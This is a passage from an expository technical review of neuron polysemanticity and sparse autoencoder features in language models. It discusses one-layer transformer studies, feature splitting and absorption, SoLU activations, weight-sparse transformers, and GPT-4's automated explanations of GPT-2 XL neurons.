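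This is a very large gap, but Jermyn was the only annotator and also co-wrote the paper. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because neurons fire far more often than features. On random text, the average feature was at zero on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%. A score of 0 could mean either that a neuron has four recognisable meanings or that its examples make no sense at all. The ratings therefore show that most neurons in this model have no good single description, but not how many are mixtures of clear features.

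The features were also less consistent at low activations than at high ones (25% and 98% for Arabic script). Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the feature it should represent, in which case other features would activate it weakly. Some polysemanticity may therefore remain in the dictionary, at the low end of each feature's activation range.

"Towards Monosemanticity" repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with the language model Claude 2 as the judge. Claude read examples from across the range of activations, described the feature or neuron, and predicted its activation on every token of new examples. Its predictions were clearly better for features than for neurons.

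However, the size of this advantage depends on the scoring. Half of the new examples came from text chosen because the feature or neuron was active there. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match how often they occur in ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Most features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so after reweighting, nearly all the weight is on text where the feature is inactive, and even a few false predictions of activity lower the score sharply. This is a harsh test for descriptions of rare features, but the low scores still mean that the descriptions didn't predict exactly when a feature would fire.

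Claude also judged whether particular tokens were likely to come next, given only the description. Half the tokens had high logit weights and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude's average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons. The test excluded the ten tokens with the highest logit weights, which Claude had seen when it wrote each description. The autoencoder learned the features without using the output weights, so this result supports the claim that the features matter to the model.

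To measure how much of the layer's work the dictionary captures, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the loss with two others:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss with all neurons set to zero. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79%, and the largest, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

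The first dictionary recovers 79% of the loss, but this does not mean it explains 79% of the layer. Setting every neuron to zero does so much damage that recovering much of the loss is easier than it sounds, and the paper notes that a model trained from scratch with a small MLP can reach similarly high figures. The 79% also includes the contribution of features that nobody can interpret. The unrecovered loss may involve a great many rare features, any of which could be another role of a neuron like 489.

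### Features of the model or of the text

A dictionary feature might reflect a pattern in the text that would show up in the activations of almost any network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Shuffling keeps the individual weights but destroys any structure they had gained from training.

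It found many features that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team couldn't make much sense of them.

There is a simple reason why single tokens can survive. Each token enters the model as a particular vector, and if a vector x is a sum of features d_j with strengths z_j, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

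W x = W Σ_j z_j d_j = Σ_j z_j (W d_j)

W changes the directions but not the strengths, so the result has the same sparse structure, even if W is random. ReLU complicates this. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found in toy experiments that a random two-layer MLP with ReLU can preserve such structure, and may even make the data look sparser.

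Surprisingly, in the one-layer study, features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained model when Claude predicted their activations. Descriptions of single-token features, such as "fires on the word 'file'", are very easy to apply. When Bricken and colleagues excluded these features, the trained model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about the same as polysemantic neurons. Jermyn also rated the trained model's features higher. When Claude predicted logit weights, its predictions for the shuffled model's features were no better than chance.

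Heap and colleagues investigated this in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of several versions with random weights. To score a feature, they gave a language model the feature's description and passages with certain tokens marked, and asked it whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Features from the trained and random versions scored about the same in the largest model, but in the smallest, those from the random versions scored noticeably lower. As another control, the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance. This fits the idea that the random models were passing on the identity of the tokens.

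In the one-layer study, automated scores separated trained from random models on the logit test, but on the activation test the random model had the higher median. Heap and colleagues cite the study as a case in which automated scores did separate the two, so its results agree with theirs more than they suggest.

They also found a measure that distinguishes the two kinds of model better. For each feature, they calculated the entropy

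H = −Σ_t q_t ln q_t

where q_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its top examples. H is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token, and 2.08 for one spread evenly over eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score isn't evidence that they do.

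In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed every feature's direction at random in one version, fixed the encoder in another, and in a third let each direction move no more than about 37 degrees from a random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. The 37-degree limit greatly restricts the choice of directions, but it still allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from outside the starting direction.

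A synthetic test used 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

This matters for individual neurons because a neuron's role in a feature is its coefficient in that feature's direction. If interpretability scores hardly drop when the directions are random, Korznikov and colleagues have shown that a feature's good score doesn't validate the list of neurons that make it up.

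The Arabic feature has better support. Its logit weights are the sum of the neurons' logit weights, each multiplied by the feature's coefficient for that neuron, and random coefficients would almost never single out Arabic tokens. But this doesn't confirm every coefficient. The MLP's output weights turn 512 activations into a vector of 128 numbers, so at least 384 dimensions of activation can't affect the output. The autoencoder has to reconstruct those dimensions too, but tests of the output can't show whether a feature's coefficients are right in them. The claim that feature 3450 represents Arabic script is therefore much more secure than the claim that it involves those particular 27 neurons.

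### Do other autoencoders find the same features?

If dictionary features belong to the model, they should reappear when the model is trained again. Bricken and colleagues tested this fairly strictly by comparing dictionaries from their two separately trained models. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way, so the features were more reproducible than the neurons.

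Features that fire on the same text can still have different logit weights. The two Arabic features have an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. Another pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The only token with a high weight in both is the full stop that follows "pone". The other weights seem to be interference that does little harm, because the rest of the model already rules those tokens out. The same is probably true of many neurons, so it is safer to interpret only the tokens whose weights clearly stand out.

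Later studies found less agreement, even between autoencoders trained on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights. In a related experiment, the research group EleutherAI found that about 53% of features were shared and that many of the unshared ones were interpretable, so those aren't simply failures.

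The one-layer model's dictionary should be more reproducible than the Llama one. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of features grows, and is higher for autoencoders trained with the kind of sparsity penalty that Bricken and colleagues used. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders with ReLU, reported that more than 90% of features were shared. The one-layer dictionary has 4,096 features and uses the older design, so it is more like the GPT-2 dictionaries than the Llama one, but nobody has reported the overlap between two autoencoders trained on this one-layer model.

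Unstable features may also matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared many autoencoders and found that the features that reappear across them carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of them tend to occupy the same small region of activation space across autoencoders, and each autoencoder divides that region differently.

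Some of a neuron's listed roles would then depend on the autoencoder. Suppose one autoencoder divides Arabic text into news and religious writing, and another divides it into formal and informal language. A neuron active on all Arabic text would have a different pair of roles in each dictionary, although Arabic would account for about the same amount of its activity in both. A contrast as wide as the one between Korean text and HTTP requests is much less likely to depend on the choice of autoencoder.

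## Base64 text in two one-layer transformers

One of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied in a one-layer ReLU transformer responds to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text. The most similar neuron in that model also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. An earlier one-layer transformer, which Elhage and colleagues trained for *Softmax Linear Units*, appears to have a single neuron for base64. It used SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, and at first sight the base64 neuron suggests that SoLU had this effect.

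### How base64 works

Emails and web pages sometimes have to carry images or other data in a format meant for text. Base64 makes this possible by writing the data with 64 common characters: A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /. A computer stores the word "cat" as three bytes, or 24 bits:

01100011 01100001 01110100

Base64 divides the same bits into four groups of six:

011000 110110 000101 110100

In decimal, these are 24, 54, 5 and 52. The 64 characters are numbered from A = 0, so these four numbers become "Y2F0". Three bytes always become four characters in this way.

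Most base64 looks random, so a small model can rarely predict the exact next token. It can still learn that more base64 usually follows and that ordinary English words are unlikely.

### A dedicated neuron and a mixed one

The neuron in the SoLU model seems to follow this rule. Its top-activating examples are base64 text. Its logit weights raise the scores of mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words and lower those of common English words. In a one-layer model, top-activating examples and logit weights together describe nearly everything a neuron does from input to output.

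Among the neurons in the ReLU model, neuron 470's activations correlate best with the base64 feature (number 2357), but the correlation is only 0.18. Its logit weights also differ from those of the SoLU neuron. They raise the scores of base64 tokens somewhat, but raise those of other tokens, such as filename endings, much more.

| | Fires on | Raises the scores of |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU neuron | Base64 | Mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words |
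| Neuron 470 (ReLU model) | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses and more | Mainly other tokens, such as filename endings, and base64 tokens somewhat |
| Feature 2357 (ReLU model) | Base64 | Tokens specific to base64 |

Neuron 470 is a weaker example of polysemanticity than the neuron that mixes citations with Korean, though it is clearly not a base64 neuron. Code, HTML and web addresses are all technical text found online, and web addresses can themselves contain base64, so the neuron might respond to one broad feature, such as "text meant for a computer". Its preference for filename endings fits that reading fairly well, since they occur in both code and web addresses. Bricken and colleagues don't report ablating the neuron on each kind of text, which would help to show whether it serves several functions.

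The base64 feature is less clearly defined than the Arabic one. "Fr" can be part of a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French, so a model shouldn't raise the score of "Fr" as much as that of a token found only in base64. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the feature and an automatic measure of whether a string could be base64. They think the correlation is low mostly because the measure also counts hexadecimal, which uses only the digits and the letters A–F and has its own feature in the dictionary. The second ReLU model has a very similar base64 feature, and the correlation between the two features is 0.85.

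The evidence for the SoLU neuron is weaker than for this feature. Elhage and colleagues found it during an informal exploration of the model that wasn't meant to be rigorous. The two models were also trained on somewhat different data, and comparing one neuron from each can't show that the activation function caused the difference between them.

### One base64 feature becomes three

The number of base64 features grows with the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, as many as the model has neurons, the ReLU model's dictionary has a single base64 feature, number 45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 features it has three, and with 16,384 it has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

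Together, the three features in the middle-sized dictionary cover about the same tokens as the original feature. Feature 2357 fires mainly on letters and feature 2364 mainly on digits. Both raise the scores of largely the same tokens, except that feature 2364 gives much lower weights to digits.

This pattern comes from how the tokenizer divides the text. In random base64, a digit is as likely as a letter to be followed by a digit. But the tokenizer keeps adjacent digits together, so it would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", not "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". After a single-digit token, the model can therefore rule out a digit as the next character. Ten of the 64 characters are digits, so this raises the probability of each remaining character by about 19%.

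The third feature, 1544, puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded its top examples and found ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation, which none of the top examples for the other two features contained.

Encoded text is more predictable than most other encoded data. Some letters and words are more common than others, so some base64 sequences are too. Every ASCII byte also starts with a 0, so the first character in each group of four must come from the first 32 in the base64 alphabet (A to Z and a to f), as in "Y2F0" and "ICAg". A feature that picks out encoded text could help the model predict better, although Bricken and colleagues didn't establish which of these regularities it uses.

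"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that a layer contains many closely related features with similar directions, which a small dictionary merges and a larger one describes more finely. But the finer features don't always form a neat tree. Among features for technical writing, for example, those in one dictionary both split and merge to form those in the next.

### Counting the roles of a neuron

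Splitting makes it difficult to say how many roles a neuron has, because the count can change with the size of the dictionary even though the neuron stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical neuron helps represent only base64 and Korean. We might count two roles with the smallest dictionary. If the neuron takes part in all three base64 features of the next dictionary, we would count four, and perhaps dozens with a still larger dictionary.

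It makes more sense to group the features before counting roles. The letter and digit features fire in the same kind of text and favour nearly the same tokens, so for most purposes they have one role. Base64 and Korean remain separate under any sensible grouping. A count of roles is still meaningful only at a stated level of detail.

A related problem can make the list of features inaccurate as well as long. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A feature that responds to "short" in its various forms fired instead.

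Chanin and colleagues had trained a separate linear classifier to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature pointed in that direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the part of the feature that pointed along the classifier's direction, ablating the rest no longer had a significant effect. The narrower feature had taken over part of the broader one's function, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

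Absorption happens because the autoencoder's training penalises activity. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is active at strength 1 on all base64, and the second is active at strength 1 only on base64 that encodes text. The activations are (1, 0) on other base64 and (1, 1) on encoded text. The natural dictionary has one feature per neuron:

d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1)

On encoded text both features must be active at strength 1, so the total activity is 2. An alternative dictionary keeps the first feature but replaces the second:

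d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.71, 0.71)

The second feature can now reconstruct encoded text by itself, at strength 1.41. This is just as accurate and has a lower penalty, so training favours this dictionary. Its first feature no longer activates on encoded text, even though that text is still base64.

The first neuron responds the same way to base64 whether or not the base64 encodes text. But because it has a coefficient in both features, it wrongly appears to have two roles in this dictionary, one for base64 that encodes text and one for base64 that doesn't.

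Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, where the rate is how often absorption occurs among the words the classifier recognises. Rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, so a larger dictionary isn't necessarily more accurate. The measurements come from one spelling task and depend on the classifier's direction being correct, so they don't show how often absorption distorts the list for a typical MLP neuron.

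Splitting and absorption can be hard to tell apart. Feature 2357 doesn't fire on single digits in base64. These gaps are unexplained if we describe it as a base64 feature, but expected if we describe it as a feature for letters in base64. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" is a much less natural description than "letters in base64".

### How SoLU favours single neurons

Researchers could avoid these difficulties if they could train a model whose neurons had one role each. This was the aim of SoLU. It resembles GeLU, which for a single input x is approximately

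GeLU(x) ≈ x × sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x. SoLU replaces it with a softmax, which depends on the inputs to all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i × exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

The softmax values add up to 1, so the neurons compete. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with three approximate examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
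| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

In the first example, the two large inputs suppress the two small ones. The other two examples show why a model trained with SoLU can preserve a feature's strength by dedicating a neuron to it.

The normalisation step that Elhage and colleagues added to restore performance was a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. This undoes much of the suppression. Consider a layer of eight neurons and two inputs of equal length:

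| | One neuron | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 2 on four neurons, 0 on four |
| After SoLU | 3.5 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 0.44 on four neurons, 0 on four |
| After LayerNorm | 2.6 on one neuron, −0.4 on seven | 1 on four neurons, −1 on four |

After SoLU, the first vector is four times as long as the second. After LayerNorm, they have the same length again. The researchers read the activations before LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature looks negligible, but the rest of the model receives the activations after LayerNorm.

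The algebra makes the same point more generally. Multiplying a whole vector by a constant doesn't change its LayerNorm, so the softmax's denominator cancels out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

The competition created by the denominator therefore changes the numbers that researchers look at but not the model's output. The exponential still favours large inputs over small ones, so a feature with its own neuron can drown out a spread-out feature when both are present. The spread-out feature comes through at full size when no feature with its own neuron is present.

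### Sixty neurons at a time

Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU transformers of five sizes, from one layer to 64, to find out whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret. They tested 660 neurons, 60 from each of these ten models and 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. The evaluators, who were also authors of the paper, didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets that activated it strongly and spent one to two minutes looking for a rule. A neuron passed if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

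In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. With 240 neurons of each kind, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or that SoLU may work less well at that size.

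LayerNorm alone also seemed to help. The 16-layer model with LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so the activation function may not account for the whole improvement.

The three evaluators also had different standards. Two of them passed about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the third passed 20% and 60%. In discussion afterwards, the third seemed less willing to ignore small activations. None of them saw examples chosen to show where a neuron did not activate, so they could have mistaken a neuron that responded to only some cases of a pattern for a detector of the whole pattern.

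Elhage and colleagues later questioned judging neurons by their strongest activations, particularly in models trained to have clean large activations. SoLU is one method of training such models. It can make a neuron's strong activations cleaner while leaving its weak ones as mixed as before, and this would count as a success under that test. The same doubt applies to the base64 neuron, because the case for it also rests partly on strong activations.

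### The "left" and "right" neuron

In the original paper, Elhage and colleagues examined a range of neurons on text that activated them at different levels, before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable fired on many more unrelated things after LayerNorm, particularly at low activations.

One author then checked this more carefully for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts, as in "left arm". He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before.

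We would expect this if other features were encoded in small activations. On a token where no neuron is strongly active, the standard deviation is small, so LayerNorm enlarges all the activations. A weak activation of the "left" and "right" neuron, negligible before LayerNorm, can then become large enough for the model to use as part of a feature spread across neurons.

The check was informal. It covered one neuron, and the person who sorted the examples knew which side of LayerNorm each came from. Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias, and the arithmetic of LayerNorm is an independent reason to expect something like it. But the arithmetic doesn't identify the unrelated features or show that the model relies on them. Establishing that reliance would require removing the small activations and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

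If the explanation is right, SoLU makes some features easier to find and others harder. Bricken and colleagues later drew a similar conclusion. A researcher who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could easily believe that the visible features were the only ones.

### Why a shared neuron can lower the loss

Even the models that Bricken and colleagues trained with only one neuron active at a time had polysemantic neurons. In their example with four equally common features, A, B, C and D, a single neuron that fires on both A and B gives a lower loss (ln 2, or about 0.69) than one dedicated to A (¾ ln 3, or about 0.82). The shared neuron rules out half of the features whether or not it fires, though it never identifies one with certainty.

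The advantage grows when there are more features. Narrowing the answer down to k equally likely tokens leaves a loss of ln k. If n equally common features are possible and the neuron fires on k of them, the average loss is therefore

(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k)

The loss is lowest when the neuron fires on half of the features (k = n/2). With 1,000 features and no neuron, the loss is 6.91. A neuron dedicated to one feature reduces it by only 0.008, while one that fires on 500 reduces it by 0.69. By this reasoning, dedicating one of a model's limited neurons to something as rare as base64 would be wasteful.

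The result depends on how common the features are and on the type of loss. If A were present half the time and the other three a sixth of the time each, a dedicated neuron for A would give a loss of 0.55, and a neuron shared by A and B would give 0.61. If training minimised the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the two neurons in the original example would tie at 0.5. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues note that this avoids the problem in the dictionary itself.

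Most importantly, the example has too few neurons. With three neurons, of which at most one could be active, A, B and C could each have its own neuron and the model could recognise D when all three were off, so the loss would be 0. Real models also have attention and a direct path from the current token to the output, which may already rule out most of the alternatives. The calculation explains why a shortage of neurons leads to sharing even without superposition, but it doesn't show that every sparse model must be short of neurons.

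Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes couldn't make a language model fully monosemantic, but a newer result is more encouraging. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes language models whose MLP blocks keep only the K most active neurons on each token. The main model, with K = 8, had neurons that the paper calls highly monosemantic, with an automated interpretability score of 0.866. The paper also reports that moderately wider layers can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity, as one would expect if the shortage of neurons was part of the problem. However, automated scores can be fairly high even for neurons in models with random weights, so 0.866 doesn't mean that 87% of the neurons have a single role.

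### Transformers with few connections

Another approach limits the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons. They also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

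The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform it when every other activation was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

In the small circuit for quotation marks, two neurons in the first MLP block produce two signals, one positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark and the other positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Fixing the activations outside the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task. Across the tasks, removing the circuits while leaving the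 rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

One or both neurons may still be polysemantic. The two neurons and the attention head's two main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The others could serve different purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked such components on the full range of training text, some had exactly the same meaning as in the task, but others didn't. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. The model was also trained only on Python, with no Korean or English dialogue for a neuron to respond to alongside code, so it may be an easier case than a general language model.

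Cutting a circuit out of a model can also change what its parts mean. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had found, but one component of an MLP block's output distinguished questions from statements only in the cut-down model, not in the full one. The search also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, which was to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten. The post attributes these problems to the search method rather than to sparse training itself, so the safest way to assess a neuron's role is to examine it in the intact model.

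Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time in full models. They set an MLP weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover very little. The rule also had to work on new text.

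| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on Python | 15% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison, because those models share an architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the share more than sixfold, but over 90% of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule. Some of them have so little effect that there may be nothing to explain. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a reliable rule.

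Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two models' activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

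## GPT-2 XL neurons and the test of one-sentence explanations

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. At two minutes per neuron, one person would need about five years of full-time work to study them all. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron, such as "days of the week". They scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

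The low scores can't be read as a count of polysemantic neurons. A monosemantic neuron can score badly, and a polysemantic neuron can score well even though no single short explanation can fully describe it.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the team kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the neuron's activation beside every token, and wrote an explanation of the neuron.

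GPT-4 then had to simulate the neuron. It received the explanation and some further excerpts without their activations, and predicted the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the truth:

score = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ_t (a_t − ā)² × Σ_t (s_t − s̄)²]

Here a_t is the true activation on token t, s_t is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

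Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 4 and 0, with the 8 on "Monday" and the 4 on "Facebook". Suppose also that GPT-4 would predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 from the explanation "days of the week". The explanation would score 0.88, although it misses one of the two tokens that activate the neuron.

The choice of test excerpts also matters because most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain nothing that activates a given neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore also calculated "top-and-random" scores, on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that this was partly a way to evaluate the method as if someone had already solved polysemanticity.

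A correlation with activations doesn't show whether the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. For that, the OpenAI team devised an ablation score:

ablation score = 1 − D_simulated / D_mean

D_simulated measures how much GPT-2 XL's predictions change when the simulated activations replace the true ones, and D_mean measures the change when the neuron's average activation is used instead. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they are no better than the constant average. Ablation scores take a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

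### How the neurons scored

Most explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.15. Scores were generally low on random text and higher on a mix of top-activating and random text. They were also lower in later layers.

The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, whose explanations captured over half the variance in their activations (a correlation above 0.71). OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and described most of them as not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the top 1,000 neurons scored between 0.83 and 0.98 and were mostly in the first few layers.

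GPT-4 explained neuron 131 in layer 5 well. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows it firing on a citation of an ancient text, "Testament of Moses 1:16–17", as the explanation predicts. The activation of other neurons depends on context. Pichat and colleagues list one that fires on "together" only after "get", one that fires on "had" only in hypothetical statements, and one that fires when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. Each of these could have a single role, but an explanation of the first that mentioned only the word "together" would be too broad.

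Neuron 3024 in layer 23 is harder to classify. In *Shiva's Right Foot's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer found that it fires on cooking instructions, such as one for whipping cream with vanilla and icing sugar, and on passages from erotic stories. The strongest examples are mostly about cooking, and the erotic passages appear only further down the list, so a reader who stopped early would probably call it a cooking neuron.

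Two other neurons in the same layer fire on varied examples, but each seems to respond to one broad concept rather than several unrelated ones. Neuron 2721 fires on magic, Beowulf's monsters and Odysseus, which all fit a description like "fantasy and myth". Neuron 5243 fires on "stand up for", "give comfort to" and "strengthen", which could all describe how someone treats a loved one.

### What a low score can mean

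OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* quotes an interview in which Jeff Wu, one of the researchers, said many neurons "activate on five or six different things" with no discernible pattern. He added that sometimes there is a pattern, but GPT-4 can't find it.

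A rough calculation suggests that a few roles can't account for such low scores. Suppose that k unrelated kinds of text activate a neuron equally strongly and equally often in the test excerpts, and that the explanation covers one of them perfectly. If the neuron is inactive on most tokens, the score is about 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two roles and 0.41 for six. A score of 0.15 would require about 44 roles. A typical neuron might have that many, but it seems more likely that GPT-4 often failed to describe or simulate even one role accurately. A sentence that tries to cover all the roles may score even lower, because it can become too vague to predict anything. *NeuronScope* (2026) and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) present methods that give each neuron several descriptions instead.

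A low score can result from a poor explanation. Lee and colleagues took neurons with original scores above 0.35 and had GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, explain them again. The new explanations scored 0.24 on average with OpenAI's prompt, which listed every token with its activation, and 0.29 with a simpler prompt, which gave the plain text and a list of the most activating tokens. The neurons and the simulator were the same, so the difference came from the explanations. GPT-4's scores barely depended on the prompt, but OpenAI found that even GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. Asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations raised the scores.

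The low scores may also be partly due to the simulator. Lee and colleagues couldn't use GPT-4 as a simulator, so they used a version of GPT-3.5. Even with GPT-4's explanations and the original prompt, neurons from the group that had all scored above 0.35 averaged only 0.23. Some of this drop would have happened with any simulator, because neurons picked for high scores on one noisy test tend to score lower on the next. But when five of the paper's authors compared such explanations with the neurons' activations, they gave GPT-4's an average of 4.4 out of 5, so explanations that people find good can evidently still score badly.

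Bills and colleagues also looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction in a layer's activations, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the neurons. GPT-4 can therefore explain and simulate some directions in this layer quite well, which suggests that the neurons' low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. However, the procedure could adjust thousands of coefficients to fit each direction to the simulator's predictions, so the higher scores don't show that the neurons scored badly because they were polysemantic.

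### What a high score can miss

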